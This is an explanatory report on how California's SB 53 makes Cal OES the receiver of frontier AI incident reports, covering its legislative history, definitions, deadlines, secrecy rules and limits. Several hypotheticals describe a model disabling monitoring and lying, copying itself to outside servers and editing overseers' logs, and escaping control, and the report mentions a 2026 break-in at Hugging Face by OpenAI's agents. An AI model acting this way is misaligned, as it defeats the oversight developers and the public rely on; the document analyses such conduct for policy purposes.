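# The California Office of Emergency Services as receiver of AI incident reports under SB 53

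## How an emergency agency came to receive AI incident reports

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is the state agency that prepares for disasters and coordinates the response to them. Under the California Emergency Services Act, it works with other state and local agencies to set up the emergency management system that all responders in the state use. It was also required to write an after-action report within 180 days of a declared disaster, and the California Legislature's *AB 2475* (2026) has since changed that requirement to two reports.

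Since 1 January 2026, the office has also been responsible for receiving reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful AI models. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, created this duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Cal OES (2025) listed SB 53 among that year's bills, alongside a vetoed measure on price gouging and one on fire standards for buildings.

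The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), part of Cal OES, runs the reporting portal, which appears on the centre's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre's main task under state law is to make damaging cyber incidents rarer and less severe. It warns government bodies and companies of attacks, shares threat information and leads the state's Cyber Incident Response Team. Its members include the Highway Patrol, the Attorney General's office, the University of California, the FBI and the Secret Service. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August 2026 hearing, describes the centre as the state's hub for coordinating cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a narrower field than that of SB 53, which covers biological weapons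 as well as hacking.

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives Cal OES a short list of duties. The office must set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents". The term covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. Cal OES must review every incident report it receives from a developer. It must also keep a confidential channel for developers' summaries of the risks of using their own models in-house, and from 1 January 2027 it must write a yearly anonymised report for the Legislature and the governor.

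Most of the rest of SB 53 deals with what developers must publish. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The Act also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster if legislators fund it.

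### The vetoed bill and the working group

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, to keep the ability to shut it down, and to hire outside auditors. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the scheme. As passed, the bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

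Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's earlier AI safety bill, in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and so might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to work out the basis for a better-grounded law.

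Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended "adverse event reporting", which governments use to collect reports of vaccine reactions, aircraft incidents and cyberattacks. The group argued that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every bad outcome, and that regulators cannot list in advance all the ways a general-purpose technology may do harm. Reports from actual use would help regulators learn of harms they had not foreseen. Reporting would also encourage companies to fix faults before they became expensive, and would quickly get information to whoever could act on it. The cost should be modest, since companies incur costs only when something has gone wrong and the agency mostly waits for reports to arrive.

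The group acknowledged that reading and investigating reports costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cited an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting to the federal agency CISA would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they thought the benefits were likely to be far larger. The group also noted that people fail to report incidents, sometimes even when the law requires it, as with vaccine reactions. It advised starting with a narrowly defined set of harms, because broad criteria elsewhere had buried useful reports among useless ones, and then reviewing the criteria as reports came in. It recommended requiring developers to report and making reporting voluntary for users.

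They were much less definite about who should receive the reports. They listed the recipient among the decisions that any designer of such a system must make, and they suggested using existing regulatory systems to save the cost of a new institution. They wanted reports to reach agencies with expertise in the relevant field, but they named no California agency in their chapter on the subject.

### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

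The Attorney General was the first proposed recipient of incident reports under SB 53. Until July 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July, announced the addition of transparency rules drawn from the working group's report, including a duty to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days.

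A week later, in their July analysis, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection questioned whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill with a 72-hour deadline. The staff proposed that a developer facing an imminent threat alert law enforcement within 24 hours and still have 15 days to file with the Attorney General. At this point, nobody had proposed sending reports to Cal OES.

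Wiener accepted that change and several others. The Attorney General would publish a yearly anonymised summary of incidents and could share reports with the governor, the Legislature and state departments. The Act kept both provisions, but Cal OES now writes the summary, and either it or the Attorney General can share reports. Wiener also agreed that developers should tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed some of their own capability thresholds, but the Act does not include that duty.

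Legislative staff wrote a new analysis for each stage of the bill, all titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the California Legislature's floor analysis of the 2 September version, the Attorney General still receives the reports. In its floor analysis of the 5 September version, an "Office of Emergency Management" receives them. No office of that name appears in the Act, and the staff evidently meant the Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second committee hearing on 11 September has the same error in its synopsis but the correct name further down.

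| | 8 July version | 2 September version | 5 September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | more than 100 | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | none | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who may revise the definition of a large developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

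The middle column calls for a little caution, because staff carry text over from one analysis to the next. For example, the analysis of 2 September still calls the civil penalty "unspecified", although the later one records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. But according to the September committee analysis, the "recent amendments", which had gone into print late the previous week, gave the reporting mechanism to Cal OES. So the office very probably entered the bill on 5 September.

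The same round of amendments narrowed what a developer has to report. In the July version, theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model) was reportable in itself, and loss of control over a model was reportable if it damaged property. From September, developers had to report either event only if it caused death or bodily injury. This went somewhat further than the working group's advice to start narrow. The group had wanted regulators to learn of unexpected dangers, and a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone is a good example of one.

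Neither the September committee analysis nor the Act's findings contain a reason for choosing Cal OES, though the findings do cover why the government needs timely reports. The transcript of the 11 September hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), contains no reason either. No member asked about the change of recipient, and the committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1. Wiener mentioned intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration", and Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, described the last amendments as the result of negotiations with the governor's administration and others. If anyone stated a reason, the most likely place was in those negotiations.

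The legislative record suggests that legislators did not choose Cal OES because it was used to acting fast. In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that law enforcement could respond swiftly in ways the Attorney General might not be able to. In September, the committee kept the sentence but replaced the Attorney General with Cal OES. On the staff's account, Cal OES was not the fast responder either, and urgent cases would still go elsewhere first.

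Cost may also have been a reason for the switch. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, had estimated that the bill would cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb the expense. The California Legislature printed that estimate in the 2 September floor analysis. But the estimate covered enforcement as well as incident reports, and enforcement stayed with the Attorney General. No document connects the estimate to the switch.

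Secrecy seems a somewhat better guess at why Cal OES was chosen. The July version of the bill required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use. The September amendments replaced this with confidential summaries to Cal OES, and at the hearing Wiener mentioned the office only in connection with those summaries. Perhaps the negotiators wanted a safe place for sensitive documents and then sent the incident reports there too. However, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that Cal OES would have to take serious steps to keep the material from criminals and foreign adversaries.

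### Whom and what the Act covers

The definitions in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code determine which companies have duties to Cal OES. They build on the term "foundation model", which means an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The threshold is a total number of operations, although the committee's July analysis describes it as operations per second.

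A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The computing power they intend to use counts along with what they have already used, so a company can fall under the Act before it finishes its first frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must send summaries about in-house use. The business groups objected to the revenue threshold, quoting the working group's warning that small companies can build influential and risky models, with the Chinese company DeepSeek as the example.

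*Catastrophic risk* is the most intricate of the definitions, and two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth more than $1 billion damaged or lost. (The committee's September synopsis gives the human threshold as 50 deaths and leaves out serious injury.) The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

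- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature excluded three sources of risk from the definition: information a model outputs that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model; lawful activity of the federal government; and harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A separate section provides that a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so a company whose shares lose a billion dollars after an attack cannot count that loss as property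 damage.

Two changes from the July draft make the definition narrower than its casualty figure alone suggests. The draft covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have allowed a series of smaller attacks to count together as a catastrophe, but the Act covers only harm from a single incident. The draft also covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas the Act's cyberattack clause requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step would seem to fall outside that clause, however large the damage.

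### Which state body does what

Cal OES receives and reviews the incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue developers for the Act's civil penalties. The Attorney General also receives whistleblower reports from employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and must publish an anonymised summary of them each year. The Act protects these employees when they disclose a danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not list Cal OES as a protected recipient, though the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

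The Department of Technology advises the Legislature on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but cannot change them itself. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to update them. It must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, and whether outsiders can verify that a given company is covered.

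## What must be reported, by whom and how fast

The California Legislature requires frontier developers to report only "critical safety incidents". Section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
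3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Several of these words are open to argument, and invented cases show where the difficulties lie.

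### Theft of weights and tampering with them

If intruders copy a model's weights in January and nobody is hurt, the developer has nothing to report, even if it notices the theft the same day. If somebody uses the stolen copy in June to plan an attack that injures a passer-by, the theft has arguably resulted in bodily injury, and the developer must report it once it discovers the connection. It may never discover the connection, because the stolen copy runs on computers it cannot monitor. The developer is more likely to learn of harm caused by tampering. If a saboteur alters the weights of a model that a hospital relies on and a patient gets the wrong dose, the hospital will probably complain to the developer.

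A developer must report the theft of a model's weights if it leads to even one person being injured, and the injury apparently need not be serious. Legislators wrote "serious injury" into the definition of catastrophic risk and "serious physical injury" into the rule on urgent disclosures, but only "bodily injury" for this kind of incident. Financial loss from such a theft does not count. If thieves used a stolen model to take $400 million from bank accounts without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft of the weights.

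SB 53 has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower chapter (section 1107 of the Labor Code). There the four kinds of incident apply to every foundation model, however little computing power went into it, and a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect and does not affect reports to Cal OES. Some summaries mix up the two definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert, lists loss of control of a "foundation model" among the incidents for Cal OES, which is the whistleblower wording. A start-up with a small model could wrongly conclude from this that it had to report.

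### Harm from a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type. The Act is unclear about whether a developer must report harm that falls below both thresholds.

A terrorist could use expert-level help from a frontier model to make a pathogen, release it in a railway station and kill twelve people. If nobody stole the weights and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer, the incident would be reportable only if it counted as harm from a catastrophic risk. On one reading, such a risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, and twelve deaths are too few. On the other, the risk of mass killing materialised when the terrorist released the pathogen, so the twelve deaths count as resulting harm.

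The stricter reading is probably right, because it fits the ordinary meaning of the words better and because without it the casualty figures would do little to limit the duty to report. The looser reading also has support. The clause itself contains no figure, the Act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and the legislature's findings stress that authorities need prompt news of emerging risks. A sensible developer would report the twelve deaths under either reading. The Act expressly allows Cal OES to write regulations only about federal reporting rules that could stand in for California's, so a binding answer would probably have to come from a court or new legislation.

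Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that California's law, like New York's and the EU's, does not define the plain word "incident". They ask how to count harm from one model spread across many people or separate deployments. If a model attacks 60 hospitals over a month and one patient dies in each, that may be one incident with 60 deaths or 60 incidents with one death each. The deaths would exceed the threshold of 50 only if they were counted as one incident.

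The word "foreseeable" is awkward too, because read literally it excludes disasters that nobody could have foreseen. The governor's working group had recommended incident reporting partly to learn of such harms. The text allows a developer to argue that it need not report an unforeseeable disaster, though the developer would have some trouble making that argument after a real catastrophe.

### Loss of control

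The Act does not define "loss of control", and the research literature is of limited help. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research report that notes SB 53's use of the term, found no adequate basis for a common, clear definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a strict definition from the 2026 AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

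The choice of definition matters in ordinary cases. Suppose a frontier model running warehouse machinery ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's arm before a technician cuts the power a minute later. In the everyday sense, the operators lost control and someone was hurt, so the developer must report. Under the strict definition, this doesn't count as a loss of control, because the technician restored control within a minute. The everyday sense seems to fit SB 53 better. The Act requires only one bodily injury here, and it would be odd to pair such a low threshold for harm with a requirement that the loss of control be nearly irreversible.

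The clause on loss of control also does not specify whose control matters, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user". In the warehouse case, the customer's staff lost control of the model, but the developer might still have been able to switch it off remotely.

If a model escapes its developer's control and wrecks a warehouse but hurts no one, the developer does not have to report it as a loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* wrongly says that loss of control is reportable if it results in "injury or major property damage", which is closer to the July 2025 draft. Property damage alone can trigger a report only as harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is $1 billion. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act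 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and these limits help explain why.

### Deception of the developer

SB 53's deception clause is the only one that requires a developer to report an incident before any harm has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a clause of this sort determines whether such an incident is reportable at all. They say that the EU AI Act, by comparison, defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

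The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question. Suppose a developer tests whether its model will switch off a monitoring program, and the model does so and lies about it. The developer need not report this, however alarming the result. But if the model does the same thing during a test of its knowledge of biology, or while writing code for the company, the exception does not apply.

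The developer must then decide whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that falsely claims to have checked its code has deceived its developer, but it has barely raised the risk of catastrophe and may not have subverted any monitoring. The case is much stronger if a model has been copying itself to outside servers and edits the logs its overseers read to hide this. Many real episodes will fall between these two. The Act gives no baseline for "increased", which could mean compared with the developer's last risk assessment, with earlier models or with what the developer believed the day before. The developer makes this judgement first and usually holds all the evidence.

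The deception must also be directed at the developer. A model that tricks a customer or an outside company while its developer can see what it is doing does not meet the definition.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California announcement, 18 November 2026) includes a recommendation to expand incident reporting. This is only a proposal, and the law still covers the same four kinds of incident.

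### Fifteen days, and twenty-four hours

Every frontier developer must report, whatever its revenue, although the Act's penalty clause names only large developers. The developer must send the report to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". If the warehouse accident happens on 2 March 2027 and the developer's engineers establish on 10 March that the model had ignored its operators, the report is due by 25 March, because the 15 days run from the discovery and not from the accident.

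It is less clear when an incident counts as discovered. If the engineers strongly suspected one on 4 March, the 15 days arguably began then. City & State (2025), a New York politics publication, read the California law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, a slow internal investigation postpones the deadline.

A separate rule covers emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Which authority is appropriate depends on the nature of the incident and on what other law requires. Cal OES might sometimes be suitable, but the developer does not have to choose it. For the warehouse, the local police or fire service would make more sense.

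The Act provides for two different communications, which may go to different bodies, but many summaries wrongly present them as one report with two deadlines. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists a deadline of 15 days for developers to notify Cal OES of an incident, or 24 hours when a threat to the public is imminent. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise describes the 15 days as "shortened to 24 hours".

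A developer that has alerted the police probably still has to report to Cal OES. A lawyer could argue that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary one, because the 15-day duty is "subject to" the emergency rule. But the two rules have different purposes and recipients, and when Assembly staff proposed the 24-hour alert in July 2025, they intended the developer to file its ordinary report as well. So if the engineers find on 10 March that the model is still running similar machinery elsewhere and could kill someone, they should alert a suitable authority by the same time on 11 March and still file with Cal OES by 25 March.

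The emergency rule has a larger gap, which summaries tend to omit, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer learns that thieves have its model weights and plan to use them in an attack tomorrow, SB 53 does not require a warning despite the imminent risk of death, because the theft has not yet injured anyone. The same is true if a model has escaped control but not yet hurt anybody, unless it also deceived its developer in the way the Act describes. Any responsible company would call the police in either case, and other laws might require it to.

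### The report and the portal

The Act lists four items for a report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer could satisfy this list in a page. It does not require the cause of the incident, the number of people hurt or the steps taken to prevent another, though a plain description would presumably cover some of this. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that state AI laws require reports but do not prescribe what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but has no duty to do so. This matters because companies have only 15 days to report, and the causes of a failure can take months to work out.

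The Act also encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. Members of the public can use the same mechanism, but the four items don't suit them well, because an outsider will seldom know whether a model was in internal use or whether it deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal-CSIC web page for the scheme, has a secure link to the portal and a QR code. The portal takes incident reports and developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and submissions are confidential. The page reprints the rule on those summaries and links to the bill for everything else. It does not give the portal's launch date or the form's questions, so the Act's four items are the best available guide to those questions.

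### Summaries of the risks of internal use

Every three months, unless they choose a different schedule, large frontier developers must summarise for Cal OES whatever assessments they have made of the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally. Internal use includes having a model write the company's code or run its experiments.

The summaries cover a gap in the Act's other transparency rules. A developer has to publish a transparency report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore use its most powerful model in-house for months without publishing anything about it, and a confidential summary may be the only regular account of the model's risks that the state receives.

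How much Cal OES learns depends largely on the developer. The rule covers any assessment the developer makes, but it does not prescribe how many to make or how thorough they should be. A separate provision limits this discretion somewhat by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If a developer commits in its framework to an assessment before each major internal release, it must carry out each one and summarise it for Cal OES.

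The Act also lets developers set "another reasonable schedule" if they communicate it to Cal OES in writing, with written updates as appropriate. They do not need Cal OES's approval. Sending a summary every six months might well be reasonable and every three years probably would not be, but the Act provides no procedure for Cal OES to reject a schedule.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated amendments with lawmakers, who introduced them in January 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so the doubts about that definition apply in New York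 too. In New York, reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services.

The current reporting rules in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) require the same four items as California's and have the same 24-hour rule for emergencies, but differ on the points below.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an ordinary report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | developer discovers the incident | developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
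| Different schedule for internal-use summaries | developer specifies it | developer requests it and the office must agree |

New York's "reasonable belief" test probably matters as much as its shorter deadline. If the warehouse engineers have good grounds for suspicion on 4 March, New York's deadline falls on 7 March. California's 15 days, on the narrower reading, don't start until the engineers reach a firm conclusion on 10 March. City & State reported that the 72-hour deadline was a late reversal, since Hochul's own proposal had used California's.

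New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which will cover most widely used frontier models. From January, their developers will have to report incidents within three days, so they may already have sent New York much the same report before one is due to Cal OES.

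## What Cal OES may do with a report and what stays secret

Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer files. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which contains most of the office's powers under SB 53, does not define "review". It sets no deadline, does not require Cal OES to reply to the developer, and lists no questions that reviewers must answer. One official reading the report once would probably satisfy the duty. Cal OES may also review reports from members of the public, but it does not have to.

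Much therefore depends on Cal OES staff. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since moved to Cal OES.

### Passing a report on

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. They only have to weigh these risks, so Cal OES could still forward a report containing trade secrets if it had a good reason.

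Forwarding a report is probably the most useful thing Cal OES can do with it, because other agencies have powers it lacks. In the warehouse example, Cal OES could send the developer's report on the injured worker to the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, which can inspect the site. If a model had helped someone make a pathogen, the state's public health department and the FBI would be the obvious recipients.

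The list of recipients leaves out city and county agencies, other states, foreign governments, other AI developers and any company the incident harmed. New York's office for frontier AI is not on it either, though that office and Cal OES may soon receive reports of the same events. The Act does not expressly forbid Cal OES from sharing reports more widely, but a cautious lawyer would probably treat the list as complete.

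The rules are stricter for developers' summaries of the risks of using their models in-house. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict these summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, and must protect them from unauthorised access. The provision that lets Cal OES forward incident reports and whistleblower reports does not mention the summaries. It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES could send legislators or the federal government a summary showing that a company's unreleased model had begun to evade oversight.

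The need-to-know rule applies to "any reports related to internal use", which arguably includes an incident report about a model in internal use. The Act expressly permits Cal OES to forward such a report but, on this reading, also requires it to limit access to people who need to know. The Act has no rule for reconciling the two.

### The exemption from the Public Records Act

The California Public Records Act gives people a right to see government records, but the Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports. (The official digest printed above the text of SB 53 mistakenly refers to "internet use".) The state constitution requires legislators to justify such a limit, and their stated reason was that publishing details from these documents might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident.

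This is a good reason for withholding some reports. An account of how a model disabled its monitoring could point attackers to a fault that the developer has not yet repaired. But the exemption covers every report, with no time limit, including reports of faults fixed years ago. Legislators were more selective about the documents that developers must publish. A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from those documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

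The exemption allows Cal OES to refuse a request for a report. It does not itself prohibit the office from publishing one, though other laws, such as trade secret law, might.

Another common argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour, though legislators did not mention this in their stated reason. Companies will presumably write more frankly if they do not expect their reports to be published, but they also have legal consequences to fear. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a frank account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. SB 53 does not stop Cal OES from sending a report to the Attorney General, who enforces the Act, and it contains no rule against using a report in court, so a developer's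 lawyers have good reason to keep reports short.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reporting. Such legal protection would probably encourage candor more than the public-records exemption does.

The exemption also might not cover a near miss that a developer reports out of caution. It applies to "a report of a critical safety incident", and a near miss usually isn't one. Cal OES invites people on its portal page to submit reports "confidentially", but the office cannot widen a statutory exemption that way. Other exemptions in the Public Records Act might still apply.

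One argument for disclosure is that, according to GovAI, the public learned of the 2026 incidents only from independent researchers, AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Secrecy also prevents other developers from checking their own systems for the same fault. The legislature's own findings call for reporting that gives "the government and the public" timely and accurate information.

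Secrecy seems well justified while a fault can still be exploited, but much harder to justify a year later. The Act does not distinguish between these cases. It guarantees people outside the executive branch only a yearly summary of incidents.

### The yearly report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws prohibit it from including. The Act sets no minimum content, so Cal OES does not have to break the incidents down by type or severity.

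Cal OES's first report is not yet due, and there is no sign that the office has issued it early. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gives the due date as 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the entry had no filing date, and Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, did not include the report. A report that arrived some weeks into January might not be late, because legislators required the Department of Technology to deliver its recommendations "on or before" 1 January 2027 but wrote only "beginning" before the date for Cal OES.

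The annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If a developer files an incident report in late December and staff have not read it when they compile the annual report, the incident cannot appear until the following year's. If a member of the public reports an incident and Cal OES decides not to review it, the incident may never appear.

It will be hard to keep the developers anonymous because there are so few of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, found that on 26 January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that OpenAI was the only large one. The number may well have grown since. If there were still only two and Cal OES reported a single incident, each company would know whether the other was responsible, and everyone else would have an even chance of guessing correctly. If Cal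 OES added the type of incident and the month, press coverage might reveal which company it was. Aggregating reports can't hide the developer when there is only one report. Cal OES may therefore decide to publish little more than the number of incidents.

If that number is zero, Cal OES will have reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026, but frontier models may still have behaved unsafely. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious and public, yet Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover it. Developers may also have missed an incident, decided that it did not qualify or failed to report it.

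How much readers can learn from a zero depends on the type of incident. A zero would be consistent with no mass-casualty disaster having occurred, but people would know about such a disaster anyway. It would be weak evidence about whether models had deceived their developers, because each developer decides for itself whether such an episode is serious enough to report.

### What Cal OES cannot do

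SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to investigate an incident. The office cannot demand a developer's logs, question its engineers, enter its premises or require it to fix a fault. If a report is vague, Cal OES can ask for more, but the developer may decline. Cal OES also cannot order a company to switch off a model, though the recommendations the Governor of California announced in November 2026 would give the state that power. SB 53 leaves in place other laws that may help in an emergency.

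Cal OES cannot use the Act to fill gaps in the reporting rules. It has no express authority to define "loss of control", add questions that developers must answer or lower the threshold for reporting. Section 22757.13 authorises it to make regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's.

The substitution would work as follows:

1. The federal government issues a law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents. Its standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.
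2. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating the document. It may decline to do so even if the document qualifies.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
4. From then on, the developer complies with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates California law, even if the federal document was only voluntary guidance.
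5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer qualifies.

This route would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, but Cal OES might stop receiving their incident reports. In that case, unless federal officials shared the information with Cal OES, its yearly report would cover fewer incidents and a count of zero would be even less informative. Large developers would still have to send Cal OES their summaries of risks from internal use, because that duty is in a different section of the law.

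Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal document yet. The closest candidate may be *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents include notifying the government. Being voluntary would not rule it out, since the Act accepts guidance that merely "states" standards.

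Cal OES would have trouble calling the federal standard substantially equivalent to California's, because the two cover different events. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. Their guidance is much broader than SB 53 in that it also covers near misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the company. But it excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, or thieves stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, California's rules could require a report, but neither event would be a control incident.

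A better candidate may come from the White House's AI task force. Hoefer reported in early November that the task force had put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

Federal law can also limit reporting to California without any decision by Cal OES. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore keep a developer from reporting an incident to Cal OES.

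### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The same maximum applies if it fails to send a required summary of internal-use risks, makes a prohibited misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Cal OES cannot fine anyone. People injured by an incident cannot collect the penalty, but they may have claims under other laws.

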